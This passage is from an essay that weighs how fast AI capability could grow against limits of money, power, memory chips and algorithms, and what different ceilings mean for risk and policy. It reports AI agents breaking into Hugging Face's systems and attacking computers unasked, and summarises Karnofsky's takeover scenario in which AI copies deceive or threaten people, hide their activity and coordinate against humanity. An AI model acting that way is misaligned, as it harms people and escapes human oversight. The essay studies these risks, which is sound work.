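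Distance also makes it hard to use so many resources as one mind. Light takes about 17 minutes to cross the Earth's orbit and about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. A computer that surrounded the Sun could work well on problems that divide into separate parts, but any thought that depended on the whole computer would take many minutes.

An AI civilisation could use the extra resources to run more minds instead of better ones. Hutter notes that if all new computing power goes into adding individuals, each individual's intelligence stays bounded. The society as a whole might still become more intelligent, as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant, but he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the result is. Even if the society didn't become more intelligent, it could become more powerful as its numbers grew.

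## Limits of money, electricity and chips

Physics would allow AI's effective compute to grow by many orders of magnitude. But money, electricity or chip manufacturing capacity could run short within a few years, long before Landauer's limit or the supply of sunlight limited growth.

### How long spending can keep growing

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft pay for much of the world's AI infrastructure. After their first-quarter results in 2026, Tom's Hardware put their planned capital spending for the year at about $725 billion, 77% more than the $410 billion they spent in 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives a similar total of $720–740 billion as of late October. Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

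World output in 2025 was $118 trillion, according to World Bank data in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*. Starting from $730 billion and growing by 78% a year, the four companies' spending would equal that after

ln(118,350/730) / ln(1.78) ≈ 8.8 years

or in about 2035. If world output also kept growing by 6% a year, its pace in 2025 before adjusting for inflation, this would take only one year longer. Spending growth has to slow well before then. All the world's investment, including houses, roads and factories, comes to roughly a quarter of output, and the four companies would pass that level in between six and seven years.

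Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, compared the cash generated by the four companies and Oracle with their capital spending. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations generated $542.9 billion, 29% more than a year earlier. Their capital spending doubled to $556.9 billion, exceeding the cash they generated for the first time in data going back to 2011. If cash keeps growing by 29% a year, spending can grow faster only if the companies borrow more, sell shares or spend their savings.

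Moody's, a credit-rating agency, thinks most of the largest cloud companies can take on more debt, but warns that higher financing costs could eventually restrain their spending. According to Moody's figures reported in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), the same five companies had about $770 billion of debt in mid-2026. They also had $2.8 trillion of commitments that mostly don't count as debt, including about $1 trillion in data-centre leases that had not yet begun.

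Forecasts for 2027 vary widely. The table combines figures from Key4biz, Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026), Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* and Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*.

| Forecaster | What it counts | Forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | All AI-related capital spending | Nearly double, to $1.4 trillion |
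| TrendForce | Nine American and Chinese cloud companies | Up 60%, to over $1.5 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs | AI spending by the largest cloud companies | Up 50%, to $1.2 trillion |
| Moody's | Six American companies | From over $800 billion to over $1 trillion |
| UBS | The largest cloud companies | Up 25% |

JPMorgan and UBS both expect spending growth to slow sharply in 2028. UBS predicts growth of 6%, and JPMorgan predicts that spending will level off. JPMorgan also expects the industry to spend $7 trillion from 2027 through 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year.

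Investors could also lose patience. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that AI is unlikely to suffer another "winter", because the funding collapses of the 1970s to 1990s happened when governments stopped paying for research that produced few results. AI companies now have paying customers and private investors, but those investors also want results. Asianet Newsable's *AI-Optimized Server Spending To Reach Nearly $957B In 2027, Says Gartner* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner has warned that companies may have to write down more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030, because AI revenue won't make all of it profitable. After the big technology companies published their autumn results, their combined market value fell by almost $900 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

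Training runs would keep growing even if budgets stopped rising, but more slowly. Suppose a company spends 2.5 times as much on its largest training run each year, and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before. At these rates, which are close to the recent pace, the computing power used in its largest run grows 3.75-fold a year. If the 2026 run needed a $30 billion data centre, the 2030 run would need one costing more than $1 trillion. If the company instead kept its budget fixed, its largest run would still grow 1.5-fold a year for as long as computing power kept getting cheaper at the same rate.

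### Electricity and grid connections

JPMorgan expects the industry to build 151 gigawatts of data-centre capacity between 2027 and 2031. If all of it ran constantly, it would use about 1,300 terawatt-hours a year, or roughly 4% of the electricity the world generates today. The world can produce that much extra electricity, but perhaps not where and when the data centres need it. Key4biz reports that a grid connection can take years in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and up to ten years in parts of Europe. Several American projects therefore plan to generate their own power.

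A ten-year queue for a grid connection delays a data centre but doesn't limit how many can eventually connect. Meanwhile, chips improve. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware rises by 40% a year, so a fixed power supply could run about five times as much computing after five years. At that rate, it would take about 16 years to reach the 200-fold improvement that Epoch AI thinks today's chip design allows. After that, a company with a fixed power supply would need a new kind of chip or better software to get more out of it.

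### Memory chips

In 2026, a shortage of memory limited AI companies more than a shortage of money did. An AI chip needs fast memory beside it to hold the model and supply the numbers it multiplies. In The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to maintain strong earnings* (2026), a Moody's analyst says that the two Korean manufacturers couldn't make as much memory as the largest AI customers wanted, and that those customers would otherwise have invested more. Fitzgerald reports a similar supply problem at Microsoft, which cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late.

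The memory shortage will probably last. Key4biz reports that customers have already reserved nearly all the AI memory that factories will produce in 2027 and 2028. A Gartner analyst said in October that high memory prices could persist into 2030. Higher prices make spending a worse measure of progress. If a company spends 50% more on servers that cost 20% more, it gets only 25% more servers.

People have predicted before that memory would stop AI progress. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk noted that the best chips had become 90,000 times faster in 20 years, while the rate at which memory could supply them with data had increased only 30-fold. It calculated that if this continued and training runs could wait at most twice as long for memory, their compute could grow only threefold by 2030. It suggested that GPT-5 might arrive in 2040 in that case.

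OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. A model's name is weak evidence of its size, but outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2024 at around 15 times GPT-4's compute, far above the predicted limit for 2030. Engineers had stacked memory chips in layers to move more data at once and had spread the work over more processors. Asterisk mentioned both methods but said heat might limit stacks to 12 layers. SK hynix announced a 16-layer stack in 2024. The shortage was real, but the forecast underestimated how far people could work around it.

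### What has happened to Moore's law

Gordon Moore's original observation was about the number of transistors on a chip at the lowest cost per transistor. Whether his law still holds depends on what one measures.

Chip clock speeds stopped rising around 2004. The cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011, according to industry figures in Asterisk, and by 2023 the newest transistors cost about as much as those of 2005. Manufacturers still fit more transistors into the same area, but each new process now adds less density than earlier ones did. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, said its 2-nanometre process was about 15% denser than its 3-nanometre process.

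AI chips have kept improving quickly, and in 2023 their speed was doubling about every two years. Designers achieved this by building chips specifically for the multiplications that AI needs, making them larger and using less precise numbers. Some of these gains can't go on for long. After moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, designers can halve the number of bits only twice more before reaching a single bit.

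Transistors can't keep shrinking. If the energy needed to switch one falls too close to the energy of random heat, it will turn on and off by itself. Asterisk cites an estimate that this will happen in silicon when the part that controls the current is 4–5 nanometres long. It also quotes a prediction that printing circuits with light will reach its limit around 2029. Manufacturers could then stack transistors in layers, but the inner layers are hard to cool.

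In Asterisk's moderately likely scenario, stacking keeps Moore's law going until 2040, and chips become 100,000 times as fast as in 2022. In its pessimistic scenario, they become 100 times as fast by 2030 and then stop improving. The higher figure conflicts with Epoch AI's limit on energy efficiency. If a chip were 100,000 times as fast but only 200 times as efficient, it would use 500 times as much power. For a chip like Nvidia's H100, that would be 350 kilowatts, enough to heat dozens of houses in winter. Progress on that scale would probably require something other than ordinary silicon transistors.

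### The cost of running models

A company trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. Gartner says demand for running models has grown faster than it expected. Reasoning models cost more to run because they may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer. Chips that are serving customers also can't be used for training.

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His 2025 essay "How Well Does RL Scale?" uses OpenAI's published charts to compare two ways of improving a reasoning model. He estimates that letting a model think for 100 times as long improved its results about as much as 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Companies can't keep making such large increases in training once reinforcement learning takes up much of their budgets. Letting models think for longer avoids that expense but raises the cost of every answer.

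High running costs could keep AI out of many jobs even if it were able to do them. If a model needs $5,000 of computing for work that a person does for $50, few employers will use it. But a given level of ability gets cheaper over time. If the cost of this work fell by three-quarters every year, the model would be as cheap as the person in less than four years.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by experts from many countries, considers a wide range of outcomes plausible by 2030. Progress could level off because of shortages of data or energy, continue at its present speed, or accelerate rapidly if AI begins to speed up AI research.

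### Doing more with the same hardware

The main argument against an early plateau is that software keeps improving. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The original estimate had a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. The table shows how much more AI could get from the same chips at these rates.

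| Halving time | Improvement in one year | Improvement in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8-fold | 20-fold |
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 180-fold |
| 5 months | 5.3-fold | 4,100-fold |

Other estimates lie within this range. Ho and Whitfill used a threefold improvement a year for language models, and in January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold.

The eight-month estimate and the earlier example of a training budget together give the effect of a freeze on spending. While the budget grows, effective compute rises by a factor of 3.75 × 2.8, or about 10.5, each year. With a fixed budget, the yearly factor is 1.5 × 2.8, or 4.2. Effective compute would then grow much more slowly, but it would still increase about 75-fold in three years.

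The calculation probably understates the effect of the freeze. The table assumes that the old rates would continue, but researchers had more computing power for their experiments every year between 2012 and 2023, and the rates might not hold during a long shortage of chips.

### Why these limits could bind at any level

Shortages of money, electricity and chips don't depend on how much humans know, unlike the limit that Hartmann expects from human data. AI might have stopped near the level of GPT-2, far below any educated adult, if investors had lost interest in 2019, and it might stop far above the best scientists if they keep funding it until 2040.

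Still, a shortage could make Hartmann's prediction come true for a while. Suppose the largest companies spend the same amount every year and their chips last five years. After five years, each year's new chips only replace the ones that wear out, so the number in use stops growing. If improvements in chips and algorithms were also running out by then, AI could plateau near the human level for decades. It would improve again if somebody found a cheaper way to compute.

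Most of the shortages mainly affect how fast AI capability grows, because companies can build more memory factories within a few years and wait for grid connections.

### Pauses

People can also decide to stop training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said the same month that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

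Short pauses have little effect on a fast trend. If capability doubles every four months, a two-week halt in progress leaves it about 8% below where it would have been. Some of that loss may be temporary, because suppliers keep delivering chips during a pause and researchers can keep looking for better algorithms. After a year-long pause, the next training run could use all the hardware delivered in the meantime. A company that pauses alone also does not slow its competitors.

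A pause is a less dependable limit than a shortage of power stations, because a decision can be reversed much faster than power stations can be built. But it is the only limit discussed here that people could deliberately set at the human level. Governments could forbid companies to train systems that outperform human experts. AI would then level off at that point for as long as every country able to train such a system enforced the ban.

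## What each ceiling implies for the timing of risk

A government that wanted to stop AI at the human level, or slow it down before then, would need to know how soon AI could reach it. The ceiling greatly affects that date only if it is close to the human level. A much higher ceiling hardly changes when AI passes people, but it lets AI keep improving for years or decades afterwards.

### When AI would reach the human level

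Setting the logistic curve equal to the human level, H, and solving for time gives

t = (1/k) · ln[H(K − A₀) / (A₀(K − H))]

As before, A₀ is the starting level, K is the ceiling and k is the early growth rate, so the early doubling time is ln 2 / k. The table gives arrival times for an imagined case in which AI starts at 1 and the human level is 10. The last column assumes an early doubling time of four months, roughly the recent pace for METR's time horizons.

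| Ceiling (K) | Early doubling times needed to reach 10 | Time at four months each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or lower | Never reaches it | Never |
| 11 | 6.6 | 27 months |
| 20 | 4.2 | 17 months |
| 100 | 3.5 | 14 months |
| No ceiling | 3.3 | 13 months |

Hartmann expects AI to level off at human knowledge "give or take a magnitude". In this example, where the human level is 10, that means a ceiling anywhere from 1 to 100. If the ceiling is 1, AI has already stopped improving and never catches up with people. If it is 100, AI passes them about two weeks later than it would with no ceiling, and its growth is still speeding up then because the inflection point is at 50. Going from the human level to nine times that level would take only about two more years, or 6.3 times AI's early doubling time.

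All of this depends on the scale used to measure capability, and there is no agreed scale. On a different scale, the inflection point could come before AI reached the human level.

Hartmann also predicts that the last steps towards the ceiling will take much longer than the first ones. With a ceiling of 11, the final doubling before the human level, from 5 to 10, takes 3.6 times as long as an early doubling, or 14 months instead of four. With a ceiling of 100, the same doubling takes only 8% longer than it would without a ceiling. The slowdown would therefore give people time to prepare only if the ceiling is barely above the human level.

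In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI as capable as all humans would arrive within two years (Fortune, 2026). He expected it to take longer to spread through society, so he predicted it would displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five years. Fortune adds that he has been largely accurate about when certain capabilities would arrive, but not always about their effects.

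### How long the climb above it could last

If the ceiling were 12 orders of magnitude above the human level, as Forethought's estimate for software would suggest, AI would need about 40 doublings to reach it. If AI also used all the Sun's energy, Forethought's total would be 32 orders of magnitude, or about 106 doublings. At four months per doubling, reaching these ceilings would take 13 and 35 years. Forethought measured from the technology of early 2025, so the true distance from the human level may differ by a few orders of magnitude, each of which would change the time needed by 13 months.

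The calculation assumes a steady doubling time. If growth followed a logistic curve instead, it would slow near the top, and AI would have reached only half the ceiling after 13 or 35 years.

Self-improvement could make the climb much faster. In the estimates that Chan and colleagues averaged, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first took four months, all 40 doublings would take less than 17 months. The generation time would probably keep them from going that fast. If no doubling could take less than a month, all 40 would take about four years.

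Physical construction could make growth much slower. The last nine orders of magnitude in Forethought's larger total come from capturing sunlight that misses the Earth, which would require about 30 doublings of the equipment. If each doubling took four months, all of them would take ten years. The world's solar capacity has recently doubled about every three years, and at that pace they would take 90 years. Robots might build much faster than people, but the speed of light would slow them beyond the solar system.

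### Dangers near the human level

Hartmann accepts that AI at or slightly above the human level would be risky, but he thinks superintelligence would be much more dangerous and harder to control. In his view, an AI that levelled off near human knowledge could not kill everyone within a day of surpassing us, so people would have time to change their laws, regulate AI and perhaps treat AI systems as citizens. He recommends being very careful with such systems, but not trying to avoid them no matter what.

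People can misuse AI that is no smarter than they are. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* cites Amodei's January essay, which warns that autocratic states could use AI for repression and individuals could use it to make biological weapons. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* relays a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen had used Claude's coding tools to work on guidance software for rockets. Claude refused many of their requests but not all, and the group did not succeed in developing the weapons. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, which is further evidence that AI can cause harm before it is superintelligent.

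A low ceiling would help against some kinds of misuse. If AI stopped improving, security engineers could spend years finding and repairing the flaws it could exploit. They could not do this as easily if every new model found flaws the last one had missed. Biological weapons are a harder case, because a single successful attack could kill a great many people before doctors had a vaccine.

Human-level AI could also be dangerous because of its numbers. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the best-known version of this argument. It starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running it. If training takes C operations and each copy needs r operations a second, the computers that trained the model could later do enough work in the same time to run

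C / (r × 3.2 × 10⁷)

copies for a year, since a year has about 32 million seconds. Karnofsky assumes 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ a second for each copy, which gives about 300 million copies. That is more than 100 times as many as there are people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, so their number could grow into the billions.

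The result depends heavily on the size of the training run. The largest runs of 2024 used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. By the same formula, that much computation could run about a million copies of a 100-billion-parameter model for a year, if each wrote 50 tokens (about 40 words) a second. That is far fewer than 300 million, but each copy would write much faster than anyone can type.

Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies would work together to overthrow humanity, and leaves the question of why they would do so to other posts. He answers several objections:

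- *People could switch off the servers.* The copies might persuade, deceive or threaten people into renting other servers for them. They might also hide what they were doing on a company's own machines.
- *Many companies and governments would have AI, so none could dominate.* This balance would not protect people if the AI systems coordinated with one another against them.
- *There would be warning signs.* Karnofsky expects some, but points out that revolutions also have warning signs and can still turn from quiet to fighting very quickly.

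These answers are plausible, but they depend heavily on the copies cooperating. If some AI systems helped people against the others, total numbers would matter much less. Copies of one model might cooperate easily because they would share goals, but they would also share weaknesses, which defenders could study in advance.

Hartmann also discusses copies, but only as a way for AI to learn faster. He argues that they would need a lot of resources and would still have to wait for events in the real world. This does not answer Karnofsky's argument that copies could be dangerous using only what human experts already know. The number of copies could also jump as soon as training ended, since the developer would already have the computers to run them. AI's power could therefore grow quickly even while its intelligence was levelling off, leaving people less time to adapt than the slowdown in intelligence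 suggests.

### Dangers on the way to a high ceiling

If the ceiling is far above the human level, the eventual plateau offers no protection. In the earlier example, a ceiling of a million would delay AI's arrival at the human level by about two minutes. AI might become able to overpower humanity when it reaches the human level, as Karnofsky thinks, or when it reaches a hundred times that level. Either way, this would happen early, when the ceiling had almost no effect on growth.

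Fast growth would also leave less time to notice and correct mistakes. If capability doubles every d months and a response takes R months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(R/d) before the response is complete. The table compares two doubling times under a very high ceiling.

| Time needed to respond | Growth at four months per doubling | Growth at one month per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 8% | 38% |
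| Six months | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| Two years | 64-fold | 17-million-fold |

With a ceiling of 11, an AI at the human level of 10 could improve by only another 10%, however long governments took to respond. A law that took two years to pass would still apply to almost the same technology it was written for. Under a high ceiling, the law might be badly out of date before it took effect.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, a talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He points out that within four years, AI went from barely being able to write a sensible line of code to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

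Ord gives other reasons to worry about rapid self-improvement. AI capabilities might advance faster than research on AI safety and faster than society could understand them. Each new model might be such a large improvement that people never had a chance to learn from the problems of intermediate ones. A single AI with goals its developers didn't intend could deliberately corrupt all its successors. And a company slightly ahead of its rivals might gain an overwhelming advantage. A three-month lead makes its AI 1.7 times as capable as a rival's if capability doubles every four months, but eight times as capable if it doubles every month.

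AI could also speed up the response. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If safety research sped up as much as other research, work that now takes years might take a few months. But people would still have to decide whether to trust safety research done by AI, and elections and treaty negotiations would be no faster.

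### What a delay costs

Slowing AI down would delay its benefits as well as its dangers. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considered a similar trade-off for technology in general. He estimated that every second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives, even if each star supported only 10 billion biological humans. With simulated minds, his estimate was about 10²⁹ lives a second.

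Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny fraction of what they offer, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He calculated that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This follows if the opportunity lasts at least a billion years, since 1% of that is 10 million.

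The argument is weaker if people never settle other galaxies, but it still holds. If people could never leave the Earth and had a million years left there, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about 10,000 years. A more serious limitation is that a delay is worth nothing unless it reduces the risk.

The argument also counts people who do not exist yet and may never. Some philosophers hold the person-affecting view that preventing someone from coming into existence harms nobody. Bostrom accepted in 2003 that people who hold this view would have to care about speed as well as safety, because people already alive might die before the benefits arrived.

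Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what this view implies for AI. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by reversing ageing. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live and would have 1,400 if their risk of death stayed as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old. If superintelligence had a probability x of killing everyone immediately, building it would still increase life expectancy as long as

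(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below 97%.

This compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but people could also wait until it was safer. A simplified version of the problem shows why the two views disagree so much about how long to wait. Suppose that safety research reduces the risk P at a rate r each year, and that each year of waiting costs a fraction h of what is at stake. Waiting is worthwhile as long as rP is greater than h(1 − P), so the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

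P = h / (h + r)

The table assumes that the risk starts at 50% and falls at a rate of 10% a year.

| What waiting costs | Loss per year (h) | Risk at the best launch time | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people now alive | 2.5% | 20% | 9 years |
| Risk of extinction from other causes | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Unused resources that will last a billion years | One billionth | One in 100 million | 177 years |

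The first row uses Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years, and the 0.1% in the second is only an illustration. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, a result close to the one in the second row. It adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk.

In Bostrom's full model, the best wait before launch is usually less than ten years. Launching early is best when safety research is very fast, because the risk soon falls, and also when it is very slow, because waiting gains little. The best wait is longest when the pace of research is between these extremes. In many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends moving quickly until AI is nearly ready and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it.

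The 97% figure measures only average life expectancy. A 3% chance of living for 1,400 years has a slightly higher average than a guaranteed 40 years, but few people would choose it. Bostrom also uses models that give less weight to each extra year of life, and finds that even high risks are often worth taking. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter worried that people would quote the paper to justify racing ahead. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but thought it could form part of a more complex view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

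Bostrom's argument for speed also requires a high ceiling. If AI levelled off at the knowledge of human experts, it might help doctors a great deal, but it would be much less likely to end ageing within a few decades. Waiting would then do far less harm than the first row suggests. A low ceiling would also reduce the danger, so it would weaken the arguments for both hurrying and delay.

### Adapting or slowing down

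Hartmann recommends monitoring AI and fitting it into society while paying attention to the world's other problems. This would be sensible if AI were about to level off, because governments could correct their mistakes as they went along. But if the ceiling is high, a government that waits for clear evidence of danger may have too little time to act.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants companies to slow down before models reach critical levels of capability. He argues that "an extra year or two" before that point could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to make AI safer. He warns that within 6 to 12 months, a group of misaligned agents might be able to take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

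In the earlier example, AI reaches the human level in 13 months. To delay that by one year, companies would have to lengthen the doubling time from four months to about 7.6 months, which is roughly half the original speed of progress. A two-year delay would require a doubling time of about 11.2 months, or roughly a third of the original speed. If companies started slowing down with only one doubling left, a one-year delay would require a doubling time of 16 months, or a quarter of the original speed.

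Slowing down too early also has drawbacks. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so he thinks researchers can now learn how to prevent such behaviour in more capable models.

Amodei's first step is to give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian countries. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general idea.

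In his second essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve its future models. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are the middle values of very wide ranges. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day period, which he estimates would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept it up throughout the transition.

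By these estimates, the waiting period alone falls well short of the year or two that Amodei wants. Lifland thinks that even two years would be too short, and that making the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the government tries to negotiate an international agreement.

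Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also believes companies can build AI safely, and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei never explains why he holds this belief, or how Anthropic would find out if he were wrong.

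Any long slowdown would need the cooperation of governments that have shown little interest in one. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and that China's *Global Times* described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could help them respond faster but does not limit how fast AI improves.

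Some measures would be useful under either ceiling. Outside testing can catch dangerous behaviour in a model whether or not its successors will be much more capable. Ord suggests requiring companies to report how long they take to develop each generation of AI. If that time began to shrink quickly, governments would have some warning that they might not have years to respond.
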